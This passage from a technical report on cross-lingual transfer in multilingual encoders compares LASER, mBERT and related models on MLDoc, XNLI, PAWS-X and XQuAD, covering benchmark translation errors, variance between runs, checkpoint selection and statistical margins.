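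They also found that the standard scoring program read numbers in the English style, so it could misread a French "2.000", meaning two thousand. GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading the answers properly added 10 points to the French score, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. More than half of the original 17.6-point gap therefore came from the scoring rather than from French or translation.

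The table shows the transfer gap, averaged over the ten target languages, before and after both corrections.

| | Original MGSM | Corrected MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 | 6.8 |

The gap almost disappears for the two strongest models but only shrinks for the smaller ones. GPT-OSS 20B still scores 18 points lower in Swahili than in English.

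The correction method tends to make the gap look small for strong models. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models got wrong in translation, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated this or reworded the question until the models could solve it. If the models had failed because their Swahili was weak, the new version might have been easier to read without being more accurate. The procedure also missed errors that didn't stop the models from answering correctly, such as a "Tuesday" that had become "Thursday" in German. The corrected test is also too easy to reveal any gap that strong models still have, since scores are 98% to 100% in every language.

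On tests where fewer scores are near the maximum, large gaps between languages remain even after native speakers have checked the translations. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) changed the numbers in the same kind of problem, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 94.4% in English but 70.6% in Twi, a language of Ghana. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) found that open models did worse in languages with less text on the web, even though native speakers had translated and reviewed the problems.

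## Multilingual BERT and LASER on MLDoc and XNLI

In 2019, Wu and Dredze compared mBERT with published results for LASER. LASER's average was 0.4 points higher on MLDoc (74.9 to 74.5) and 3.9 points higher on XNLI (70.2 to 66.3). Wu and Dredze wrote that the gap was larger on XNLI "likely because XNLI is harder". The averages are correct but cover different languages. In the five target languages that both benchmarks include, LASER's lead is slightly smaller on XNLI than on MLDoc.

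### The set-up

Wu and Dredze fine-tuned mBERT on English examples. They tried several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, and kept the settings with the best score on the English development set. For XNLI, they gave mBERT the premise and hypothesis together. For MLDoc, they gave it only the first two sentences of each story, because longer texts needed too much memory.

The LASER scores come from Artetxe and Schwenk, who trained only a small classifier on top of the frozen encoder. LASER encodes each sentence separately, so on XNLI the classifier received the premise vector $p$, the hypothesis vector $h$, their elementwise product and the absolute difference $|p-h|$. Artetxe and Schwenk chose their settings on English development data.

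Neither team used labelled data in the target languages, but the models differ in pretraining data, architecture and how much of the network is trained on the task. A difference between their scores can't show which of these matters.

### The five shared languages

Both benchmarks cover German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. The accuracies below are from Wu and Dredze's tables, but the averages and leads were calculated for this report.

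| | German | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLDoc: LASER | 84.8 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 76.0 |
| MLDoc: mBERT | 80.2 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| MLDoc: LASER's lead | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 | −5.9 | −5.0 | 0.8 |
| XNLI: LASER | 72.6 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| XNLI: mBERT | 71.1 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| XNLI: LASER's lead | 1.5 | −1.4 | −1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

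The average leads are

$$\frac{4.6+4.7+5.4-5.9-5.0}{5}=0.76 \quad\text{on MLDoc, and}\quad \frac{1.5-1.4-1.9+2.5+2.1}{5}=0.56 \quad\text{on XNLI.}$$

The two models differ more in individual languages than these small averages show. The mean absolute difference per language is 5.1 points on MLDoc and 1.9 on XNLI, so the gaps are larger on the easier task. The better model also changes between the two tasks in four of the five languages. For example, LASER leads in French and mBERT in Chinese on MLDoc, and the reverse is true on XNLI.

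The published averages also include English, where mBERT is ahead on both tasks. Without English, LASER leads by 1.2 points over MLDoc's seven target languages and by 4.7 over XNLI's 14. The increase comes from the nine languages that only XNLI covers, where LASER leads by an average of 7.0 points:

$$\frac{5\times 0.56+9\times 6.98}{14}=4.7.$$

Difficulty may still matter. mBERT might be good enough at Swahili to sort news but not to judge inferences, in which case LASER's lead in Swahili would be smaller on an easier task. MLDoc has no Swahili stories, so we can't use it to check this. Running both models on SIB-200, a topic classification benchmark covering about 200 languages, would be a better test.

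### Translated pairs and the other nine languages

LASER learned from translated sentences and mBERT didn't, which may explain LASER's lead. *Transformer based Multilingual document Embedding model* (2020) calls a direct comparison of the two unfair because their training data differ so much in quality and quantity. The table shows the XNLI accuracies in the nine languages and the number of translated sentences LASER had in each.

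| | LASER | mBERT | LASER's lead | Translated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 69.2 | 55.8 | 13.4 | 4.1 million |
| Swahili | 62.2 | 50.4 | 11.8 | 173,000 |
| Turkish | 69.7 | 61.6 | 8.1 | 5.7 million |
| Greek | 73.1 | 66.4 | 6.7 | 6.5 million |
| Arabic | 71.4 | 64.9 | 6.5 | 8.2 million |
| Hindi | 65.5 | 60.0 | 5.5 | 288,000 |
| Bulgarian | 74.2 | 68.9 | 5.3 | 4.9 million |
| Urdu | 61.0 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 746,000 |
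| Vietnamese | 72.0 | 69.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 million |

LASER's lead did not consistently increase with the amount of translated text it had. The lead was large in Swahili, where LASER had little translated text, and small in Vietnamese, where it had 4 million sentences. In the five shared languages, LASER had 4.8 to 9.3 million sentences per language, but its average lead was under a point.

Wu and Dredze's XNLI table also includes a model that helps separate the causes. Lample and Conneau (2019) trained it much like mBERT, but only on XNLI's 15 languages and without translated pairs. It averaged 68.6% in the nine languages, against LASER's 68.7%, matching LASER in Thai and beating it by 2.4 points in Swahili. A model can therefore do as well as LASER in these languages without translations. The comparison with mBERT is imperfect because Lample and Conneau's model has about 40% more parameters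 and they selected it using labelled data in the target languages.

When Lample and Conneau added translated pairs to the training of the same kind of model, its accuracy rose by an average of 3.0 points in the five shared languages and 4.1 in the other nine. That 1.1-point difference is much smaller than the change in LASER's lead over mBERT, which is 0.6 points in the shared languages and 7.0 in the others. mBERT therefore seems to be weak in some of the nine for reasons besides its lack of translated training pairs.

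One possibility is that mBERT covers too many languages for its size. Wu and Dredze suspect that pretraining only on the languages a task needs is better. In *MultiFiT*, Eisenschlos, Ruder and colleagues (2019) suggest that multilingual models poorly represent languages with little training text and split words in less common scripts into too many pieces. The splitting could explain the low score in Thai, but probably not the one in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet.

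Later attempts to train existing encoders on translated pairs had mixed results. In Wu's experiments, this improved mBERT's transfer in some cases but didn't improve XLM-R's.

### A wider gap in English

Harder tasks may still separate these two models in English. mBERT leads LASER there by 4.3 points on MLDoc and by 8.2 on XNLI.

| | English | Average of target languages | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
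| MLDoc: LASER | 89.9 | 72.8 | 17.1 |
| MLDoc: mBERT | 94.2 | 71.6 | 22.6 |
| XNLI: LASER | 73.9 | 69.9 | 4.0 |
| XNLI: mBERT | 82.1 | 65.2 | 16.9 |

One plausible reason is that mBERT can compare individual words of the premise and hypothesis, while LASER has to compress each sentence into one vector before the classifier compares them. That would matter for inference but not for classifying single news stories. Fine-tuning also lets all of mBERT's parameters adapt to the 393,000 English training pairs.

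On XNLI, mBERT scores 16.9 points lower in the target languages than in English, while LASER scores only 4.0 points lower. LASER's transfer gap is smaller partly because its English score is lower. mBERT is 8.2 points ahead of LASER in English and 4.7 behind in the target languages. Even in the five shared languages, where their scores are almost equal, mBERT's transfer gap is 10.6 points and LASER's is 1.8.

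Both models have larger transfer gaps on MLDoc, the easier task. But MLDoc's stories differ between languages, so these gaps reflect differences in the news as well as imperfect transfer.

In Artetxe and Schwenk's experiments with versions of LASER, too, the gap between versions was not always larger on the harder benchmark, XNLI. Going from one layer to five raised the average score in the target languages by 3.4 points on MLDoc and 5.4 on XNLI. But training on 18 languages instead of 93 raised the MLDoc average by 2.8 points and lowered the XNLI average by only 1.1.

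### Published scores that disagree

LASER's small lead on MLDoc also depends on which published mBERT scores it is compared with. In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) collected four published sets of results for the same pretrained mBERT. The table shows some of these results, with averages calculated for this report over the seven target languages.

| | English | French | Japanese | Chinese | Average of seven |
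|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT: Dong and de Melo (2019) | 94.2 | 80.0 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| mBERT: an earlier paper by Keung's group (2019) | 94.2 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 73.1 |
| mBERT: Eisenschlos and colleagues | 93.2 | 83.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 73.0 |
| mBERT: Wu and Dredze | 94.2 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 71.6 |
| LASER: Artetxe and Schwenk | 89.9 | 78.0 | 60.3 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

The English scores are within a point of each other, but the Japanese ones differ by 16.7 points. LASER's average is higher than Wu and Dredze's mBERT average but lower than the other three mBERT averages. The papers may have used different training settings, so this doesn't show that mBERT is better, but it does make LASER's lead on MLDoc unreliable. Published mBERT scores agree much more closely on XNLI, where they differ by at most 3.3 points in any language, and on the CoNLL name-finding tasks, where they differ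 by at most 2.4.

LASER's XNLI scores also changed slightly in a later version of Artetxe and Schwenk's paper, from 73.1 to 72.8 for Greek and from 71.5 to 72.1 for Russian. Its MLDoc scores stayed the same. The revision raises LASER's lead in the shared languages from 0.6 to 0.7 points on XNLI, which is still no larger than its lead on MLDoc.

The instructions in Hugging Face's *LASER*, a copy of the released code, list new MLDoc scores and explain that the system has improved since publication. The new scores raise LASER's lead over Wu and Dredze's mBERT in the shared languages from 0.8 to 1.2 points. Eisenschlos and colleagues ran the LASER code themselves and got 84.0% in French and 76.7% in Chinese, about 6 and 5 points above the original paper. LASER beat mBERT in Chinese by 10.5 points in their comparison but lost by 5.0 in Wu and Dredze's.

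### Ten runs of the same model

To find out how much of this variation comes from chance, Keung and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT ten times on each benchmark, using all 10,000 English MLDoc stories or all 393,000 English XNLI pairs. They changed only the random seed, a number that controls random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every 2% of the training data. For each run, they picked the checkpoint with the best English development score and tested it in the target languages. These are the MLDoc results:

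| | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (development) | 96.8 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| French | 63.4 | 78.4 | 15.0 |
| Chinese | 62.6 | 70.2 | 7.6 |
| Russian | 64.5 | 71.7 | 7.2 |
| Japanese | 60.6 | 67.7 | 7.1 |
| Italian | 63.2 | 69.2 | 6.0 |
| German | 81.7 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
| Spanish | 77.7 | 82.3 | 4.6 |

A researcher could therefore get 63% or 78% in French with the same model, data and settings, and could not tell which from the English score. On XNLI, the English development scores also varied by at most 0.9 points, while the differences in the target languages ranged from 1.6 points in Turkish to 4.3 in Thai.

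LASER's XNLI lead in the nine extra languages is much too consistent to be the luck of one mBERT run. In all nine, LASER's published score is higher than the best of Keung and colleagues' ten runs. mBERT also beats LASER in Spanish and French in every run. On MLDoc, LASER's scores in German, French and Russian fall within mBERT's range, so which model wins there depends on the run. (This comparison is rough, because Artetxe and Schwenk trained their MLDoc classifier on only 1,000 stories.)

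### Why English scores are a poor guide

Accuracy also changed a lot within each run. Keung and colleagues picked random pairs of checkpoints whose accuracy in a target language differed by at least half a point, and checked whether the English development score had moved in the same direction. Chance agreement would be 50%. On MLDoc, agreement ranged from 42% in Japanese to 59% in Spanish. With development data in the target language, agreement was at least 90%.

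English was a better guide on XNLI, with 88% agreement in French and 76% in Spanish, perhaps because the test sets are translations of the English one. But agreement was only 35% in Turkish, 42% in Vietnamese and 44% in Swahili, where a checkpoint that scored better in English usually scored worse in the target language.

Keung and colleagues think mBERT loses some of what it learned about other languages while it trains on English, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Artetxe and Schwenk saw a similar trade-off when they added English inference examples to LASER's own training. At the highest weight they tried, English XNLI accuracy rose from 73.7% to 75.2%, but the average in the target languages fell from 69.9% to 61.9%. Choosing between these versions by English accuracy would therefore favor the one that transfers much worse.

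Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, fine-tuned one model on the source language alone and another on the source and target languages together, starting from the same weights. They then mixed the two sets of weights:

$$\theta(\alpha)=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{both}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{source}}.$$

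The model at $\alpha=0$ is the zero-shot model, and the model at $\alpha=1$ was also trained on target-language labels. As $\alpha$ rose, performance hardly changed in the source language but improved steadily in the target language. This held on four tasks, with English and Arabic as source languages and eight target languages in all. These results are the evidence for Wu's explanation that English data doesn't show which weights will also work in German.

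They also found that small changes to the weights affect target-language scores more than source-language scores, which would explain why runs with similar English scores differ in other languages. XLM-R was less sensitive to such changes than mBERT, and they suggest this may be why it transfers better.

### Sampling error

Even if training always produced the same model, its score would depend on which stories happened to be in the test set. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. MLDoc has 4,000 test stories in each language, so at 75% accuracy this is

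$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{4000}}\approx 0.0068,$$

or 0.68 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 1.3 points. For a difference between two models with about the same accuracy, the usual test of proportions multiplies this by $\sqrt{2}$, giving 1.9 points. Keung and colleagues accordingly note that a 2.5-point difference would count as statistically significant.

The usual test assumes that each model had its own random sample of stories, but on a benchmark both models get the same ones. The error then depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happened on 20% of stories, the margin for two similar models would be about

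$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{4000}}\approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 points. Calculating the real figure requires each model's answers, not just its score.

Averaging over five languages reduces the margin of error on MLDoc because each language has different stories. Under the usual test, the margin falls from 1.9 points to about 0.85, still slightly more than LASER's 0.76-point lead. Averaging helps less on XNLI because all five languages contain translations of the same 5,010 pairs, so an unusual set of pairs can affect every language in the same way. LASER's 0.6-point lead there is also too small to distinguish from chance.

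Variation between runs adds considerably more uncertainty. In ten draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart. The median of Keung and colleagues' seven MLDoc differences between highest and lowest scores is 7.1 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.3 points between runs. That is more than three times the sampling error of one score.

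Suppose LASER's score had no such variation and mBERT's had this much. The 95% margin for a comparison in one MLDoc language would be

$$1.96\sqrt{2\times 0.68^2+2.3^2}\approx 4.9 \text{ points.}$$

The leads in the shared languages are between 4.6 and 5.9 points, all close to this margin. All of them would be statistically significant under a test that considers only the size of the test set. Such a test can show that two particular trained models differ, but not that one method usually does better.

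### Choosing models without target-language labels

Keung and colleagues recommend publishing an "oracle" score beside the zero-shot score. Researchers would still train on English, but would pick the checkpoint that does best on development data in the target language. Choosing checkpoints this way raised mBERT's best Thai score on XNLI over ten runs from 55.3% to 57.3%, but made no difference in French.

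The oracle score isn't fully zero-shot, because it needs labelled data in every target language, much like MLDoc's targeted protocol. In *Free Lunch*, Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023) argue that choosing models this way overstates how well transfer works, and that labelled examples usually help more in training than in model selection. They helped in training for Schwenk and Li's encoder. With 100 labelled MLDoc stories in the target language, Eisenschlos and colleagues' small model beat the zero-shot scores of both mBERT and LASER in all seven languages.

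Schmidt and colleagues propose avoiding the choice altogether. They save $k$ checkpoints during training and average their weights:

$$\bar{\theta}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\theta_j .$$

They tested this on the smaller XLM-R with five random seeds. The table shows the average scores in the target languages.

| | Checkpoint chosen on English data | Checkpoint chosen on target-language data | Average of checkpoints |
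|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Finding names | 47.4 | 51.0 | 49.3 |
| Answering questions | 54.8 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Tagging parts of speech | 68.1 | 68.8 | 68.0 |

Averaging checkpoints gave better results than choosing one using English data on natural language inference and named entity recognition, and made almost no difference on the other two tasks. It also made scores less sensitive to the learning rate. Averaging can fail when early checkpoints are much worse than later ones, as happened in some settings on question answering, which had only 3,696 English training examples.

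Averaging checkpoints from separate runs can help further, but only if the runs are compatible. Runs normally start with different random classifiers, which lead their encoders to learn unrelated representations. Schmidt and colleagues therefore trained one model first, then repeated the training with its classifier frozen. Averaging all the checkpoints from five such runs raised the inference score to 63.5 and the name-finding score to 50.0. *One For All & All For One* (2023) extends this to runs with different settings and reports results that closely track those from selecting models on target-language data.

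Researchers can also select models using labelled data from other languages. *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) trains a separate model to score candidate models from their internal representations, using development data in one or more "pivot" languages. On five tasks, this method consistently found better models than selecting with English development data, including for languages missing from the encoder's pretraining, such as Quechua and Maori.

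English data is also a poor guide when models have to write text. *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (2023) reports better results from choosing the checkpoint whose representations of English and the target language were least alike. In Chinese, this raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, by 5 points. Similar representations make transfer possible for a classifier, so using the same rule on MLDoc or XNLI might result in a poor choice of checkpoint.

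## Four kinds of model on four tasks

In the languages that MLDoc and XNLI share, the gap between LASER and mBERT was no wider on the harder task. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama, 2019), which compares four kinds of model on four tasks, has a clearer case of a widening gap. A model built on cross-lingual word embeddings scored 1.5 points higher on MLDoc than one pretrained on two languages together, but 27.5 points lower on a question-answering test.

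These models are also more alike than LASER and mBERT are. They all share a network design and were trained on Wikipedia without translated sentences, and Artetxe and colleagues used the same training settings for every model and task.

### How the models learn a second language

Each model has a table of vectors, one per word piece, and a stack of layers that turns them into vectors that depend on the sentence. The four kinds differ in how these two parts learn languages:

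- The 15-language model works like mBERT. It learns its vectors and layers from all of XNLI's languages at once.
- The two-language models learn from English and one target language, so each target language has a separate model. In one version the two languages share a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, and in the other each language has its own 32,000.
- The word-embedding model uses vectors that were learned separately in each language and then mapped into one space. Its layers learn only from English text.
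- The moved English model also has layers that learn only from English text. It learns its target-language vectors afterwards, to suit those layers.

Unlike the word averages tested on XNLI in 2018, the word-embedding model has a full set of BERT layers to process its vectors. Its weak point is the mapping. The matrix $W$ is orthogonal, which means that it preserves distances:

$$\lVert Wx - Wy \rVert = \lVert x - y \rVert .$$

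An orthogonal mapping can rotate the cloud of Chinese vectors but can't change its shape. If the Chinese and English clouds have different shapes, some Chinese words end up far from their translations, and later training never moves them.

The moved English model gets to Spanish in four steps:

1. Pretrain the whole model on English text, mainly by hiding word pieces and predicting them.
2. Freeze the layers, start a new table of vectors for Spanish word pieces, and train only that table on Spanish text in the same way.
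3. Put the English vectors back, freeze them, and fine-tune the layers on labelled English examples.
4. Swap in the Spanish vectors and run the Spanish test.

In step 2, the model has to predict hidden Spanish words using layers built for English. It can do this well by giving "perro" a vector that the layers can process much like the one for "dog", even though no dictionary links the two words.

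Artetxe and colleagues also tried three additions. They learned separate position vectors for the target language, because word order differs between languages. They added random noise to the vectors in step 3, so that the layers would work better with vectors they had not been trained on. They also inserted adapters, which are small extra layers trained on target-language text in step 2 while the original layers stayed frozen.

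### PAWS-X and XQuAD

The four tasks include MLDoc, XNLI and PAWS-X. In PAWS-X, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The task comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), an English dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on older paraphrase data scored below 40% on these pairs, and adding PAWS training data raised their accuracy to 85%.

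For *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had professional translators translate about 4,000 of the pairs into each of six languages: French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. About 45% of the test pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" scores about 55%. A model that compared only words and pairs of neighbouring words scored 55.2% with translate-test, while mBERT scored 82.3%. Word counts therefore don't help on PAWS-X, though they work well on MLDoc.

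As with XNLI, the translators saw each sentence separately. In one German pair, the English name "Slovak" stayed unchanged in one sentence but became "Slowake" in the other, so a model has to match the two forms. Yang and colleagues also found incorrect labels among the 32 test items that their best model got wrong in all seven languages.

XQuAD is a question-answering test that Artetxe and colleagues made for their comparison. A model reads a paragraph and a question, then marks the words in the paragraph that answer it. XQuAD's 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions come from SQuAD, an English dataset about Wikipedia articles, with five paragraphs taken from each of 48 articles. Professional translators translated them into ten languages.

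Translating a paragraph can make it unclear which words are the answer. To prevent this, Artetxe and colleagues put symbols around each answer in the English paragraph and told the translators to keep them around the matching words. For example, one paragraph explains that toy steam engines can have an electric heating element, and the symbols mark "electric" as the answer to a question about what type of heating element they often use.

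F1 on XQuAD measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, so unlike F1 on the CoNLL tasks, it gives credit for partly correct answers. If a model marks "electric heating element" and the correct answer is only one of those words, its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 50%. Exact match, a stricter measure, gives the same answer a score of 0.

### A gap that widens

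The table compares the word-embedding model with the two-language models with separate vocabularies. Scores are accuracies, except on XQuAD, which uses F1. The averages in the first two rows include English.

| | MLDoc | PAWS-X | XNLI | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-embedding model | 82.3 | 83.5 | 60.1 | 39.5 |
| Two-language models | 80.8 | 87.5 | 71.1 | 67.0 |
| Two-language lead, all languages | −1.5 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 27.5 |
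| Two-language lead, English only | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Two-language lead, target languages only | −1.5 | 4.8 | 11.8 | 30.3 |

In English, the two kinds of model are never more than 1.2 points apart, so they learned the tasks about equally well. The gap between them arises in transfer to other languages. On XQuAD, the word-embedding model scores 49 points lower in the target languages than in English, while the two-language models score 18 points lower.

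The averages cover different languages, which was the problem with the comparison of LASER and mBERT. XNLI's average, for example, includes Swahili, where the word-embedding model scored 34.8%, barely better than guessing. But Spanish, German and Chinese appear in all four tests. These are the leads of the two-language models in each, from the tables in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*:

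| | MLDoc | PAWS-X | XNLI | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.0 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 14.5 |
| German | −2.1 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 21.6 |
| Chinese | −0.2 | 6.8 | 12.3 | 40.5 |

The lead grows at every step in all three languages, so the choice of languages doesn't explain why it grows. XNLI includes all ten of XQuAD's target languages, and in each the lead is larger on XQuAD than on XNLI.

Difficulty in English doesn't explain the gaps well either. Both kinds of model score between 92% and 95% in English on MLDoc and PAWS-X, yet the gap between their averages is 5.5 points wider in favour of the two-language models on PAWS-X. On XNLI and XQuAD, the English scores are all between 82 and 85, but the gap is 16.5 points wider on XQuAD. The gap seems to depend more on what a task requires a model to transfer than on how hard the task is in English.

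Artetxe and colleagues explain the results in a similar way. They think keywords are enough for MLDoc, and suspect that models can also solve part of XNLI from individual words. Finding an answer in a long paragraph takes some knowledge of sentence structure. Suppose a paragraph says that toy engines use electricity and ships used coal. Both are plausible answers to a question about heat sources, and only the structure of the sentence shows which one the toy engines use.

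### How firm the result is

The word-embedding model's win on MLDoc is the least certain of these results. Artetxe and colleagues trained each model once, and MLDoc scores can vary a lot between runs, as Keung and colleagues found with mBERT. The win also depends on the choice of word embeddings. Four versions had average scores from 79.9% to 82.3%, and two of them scored below the two-language models' 80.8%. It is safer to conclude that the two kinds of model did about equally well on MLDoc.

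The leads on XQuAD are too large to be due to chance. Keung and colleagues also collected published mBERT scores on MLQA, a similar question-answering test, and these differed by 3.1 to 6.6 points in the target languages. The smallest lead on XQuAD, in Spanish, is more than twice that.

The size of the training set could explain part of the pattern. The models trained on 1,000 English stories for MLDoc, 49,401 pairs for PAWS-X and 392,702 for XNLI. Artetxe and colleagues suggest that simpler models may do relatively well on MLDoc because it has so little training data. Repeating the experiment with MLDoc's 10,000 English stories would test this. Training set size can't explain the whole pattern, because XQuAD has a smaller English training set than XNLI but a wider gap.

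The scales differ too. Guessing scores 25% on MLDoc, 33% on XNLI and close to zero on XQuAD, so a model has more points to lose on XQuAD. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much of its English advantage over guessing a model keeps in the target language $t$:

$$r = \frac{S(M,t) - c}{S(M,s) - c},$$

where $c$ is the score from guessing, or from always answering "no" on PAWS-X. In Chinese, this gives:

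| | MLDoc | PAWS-X | XNLI | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-embedding model | 76% | 47% | 55% | 24% |
| Two-language model | 78% | 63% | 79% | 73% |
| Difference | 1 | 16 | 24 | 49 |

The gap still widens in the same order, and it does so in Spanish too, but in German the gaps on PAWS-X and XNLI are equal. The choice of F1 hardly matters, since the gap between the XQuAD averages is 26.3 points by exact match.

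For other pairs of models, the gap can widen on average without widening in every language. Increasing the 15-language model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 200,000 word pieces raised its average by 1.5 points on MLDoc, 3.5 on PAWS-X, 5.5 on XNLI and 11.2 on XQuAD. In Spanish, however, the gain fell from 5.1 points on MLDoc to 3.5 on XNLI, then rose to 14.8 on XQuAD. In Chinese, the gain never exceeded 3 points and was only 1.3 on XQuAD.

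### Moving an English model

The moved English model's original layers are never trained on a second language, but it does nearly as well on XNLI as the two-language models. Each row below adds one feature to the row before it.

| | MLDoc | PAWS-X | XNLI | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word vectors only | 81.2 | 86.0 | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| Plus position vectors | 80.0 | 86.9 | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| Plus noise | 76.7 | 82.7 | 70.0 | 57.8 |
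| Plus adapters | 79.3 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Two-language models | 80.8 | 87.5 | 71.1 | 67.0 |

With noise, the moved model is 1.1 points behind the two-language models on XNLI but 9.2 behind on XQuAD. Adding adapters almost closes the XQuAD gap, but the version with adapters is 5.5 points behind on PAWS-X, so it isn't the best version on every task.

Most of the gain from adapters on XQuAD comes from Turkish and Hindi. Adapters raised the score from 17.5 to 61.3 in Turkish and from 21.5 to 61.9 in Hindi, but only from 64.3 to 66.2 on average in the other eight target languages. Turkish and Hindi had both scored about 51 with new word vectors alone, but their scores fell sharply when Artetxe and colleagues added position vectors.

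The same pretrained Turkish and Hindi models scored well on XNLI, at 68.1% and 62.5% with noise, so their XNLI scores didn't show that anything was wrong. A model may be able to judge many XNLI pairs from the words they contain, but it has to keep track of positions to mark an answer. The position vectors had also sometimes failed to train in Greek, Thai and Swahili. For those languages, Artetxe and colleagues ran step 2 three times and kept the model that did best on XNLI's development set. That check probably wouldn't have detected the problem in Turkish and Hindi.

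The moved model and the word-embedding model both pass target-language vectors through layers that learned only from English. On MLDoc, the word-embedding model is 1.1 points ahead of the simplest moved model, but on XQuAD it is 21.6 points behind. The English-only layers therefore can't be the main reason the word-embedding model falls behind. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that mapping one fixed set of vectors onto another may be too restrictive.

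### Changing one feature at a time

Models of different kinds still differ in several ways at once. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) changed the features of a single design one at a time. They pretrained small two-language versions of BERT on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese, then fine-tuned them in English on three tasks: XNLI, finding names, and dependency parsing.

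In dependency parsing, a model links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. In "The dog bit the man", it should link "dog" to "bit" as the subject. The score is the share of words with the right link and the right relation.

In the three target languages, the standard model averaged 70.2 on XNLI, 68.1 on named-entity recognition and 52.9 on parsing. The table shows how much each change altered those averages.

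| Change | XNLI | Names | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text instead of Wikipedia for the target language | −1.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| No word pieces in common | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Separate word vectors and output layer | −4.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Separate bottom three layers | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Separate bottom six layers (of eight) | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |

Parsing has the lowest scores but the smallest losses in four of the five rows. If low scores are a sign of difficulty, these models usually differed least on the hardest task.

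Factors other than difficulty can also widen a gap. The French and Russian name data came from Wikipedia, so pretraining on web text instead made the model less familiar with the test material. Its score fell by 5.8 points in French and 11.3 in Russian. The score fell by only 1.7 points on the Chinese test, which used English and Chinese data that didn't come from Wikipedia.

Wu and colleagues write that "the more complex tasks seem to have larger performance gaps" when discussing how scores fall as languages become less like English, not differences between methods. The standard model scored 5.3 points lower in Chinese than in French on XNLI, 16.2 lower on recognizing names and 44.4 lower on parsing. Only XNLI uses the same items in both languages, so the larger differences on the other two tasks may come partly from the data.

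### Later results

Both 2019 papers found that languages don't need to share word pieces for transfer to work. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with small generative models, which learn by predicting the next word piece. They trained each model on English and one other language. In some models, they gave every word piece in the second language its own vector, even when the same string appeared in English, without changing where the text was split.

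With no shared pieces, accuracy on XNLI fell from 74.6% to 42.7% in Spanish and from 69.4% to 35.0%, close to chance, in German. English scores hardly changed. The disagreement may be because the 2019 models learned by filling in hidden words, but the pretraining text and other details also differed.

In Spanish, the gap between models with and without shared pieces widened from 31.9 points on XNLI to 45.4 on XQuAD, but in Chinese it narrowed from 26.9 to 23.4. The Chinese model with shared pieces had an F1 of 26.1 on XQuAD, so the gap there could not exceed 26.1 points.

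In more recent models, too, the kind of task can matter more than its difficulty. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) fine-tunes XLM-R and Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger generative model, on the same English data and compares them.

| | XLM-R, English | Llama, English | XLM-R, target languages | Llama, target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 96.2 | 90.9 | 62.0 | 38.8 |
| Finding names | 82.0 | 72.5 | 49.1 | 31.6 |
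| Inference | 83.5 | 90.2 | 54.6 | 56.5 |

Tagging parts of speech is the easiest of the three tasks in English, but it has the widest gap in the target languages, at 23.2 points. Llama is slightly ahead on inference. XLM-R does better on the two tasks that label individual words, possibly because it uses the text on both sides of a word, while Llama uses only the text before it.

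## XTREME and XTREME-R: many tasks in one score

An encoder can be the best at finding names and still do worse than others on inference, so a single task isn't enough to choose an encoder. Before 2020, researchers usually tested a new encoder on a few tasks they chose themselves, often in closely related languages. Hu and colleagues built XTREME so that everyone would use the same broad set. It covers nine tasks and 40 languages, and ranks models by their average score across the tasks.

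### Choosing the tasks and languages

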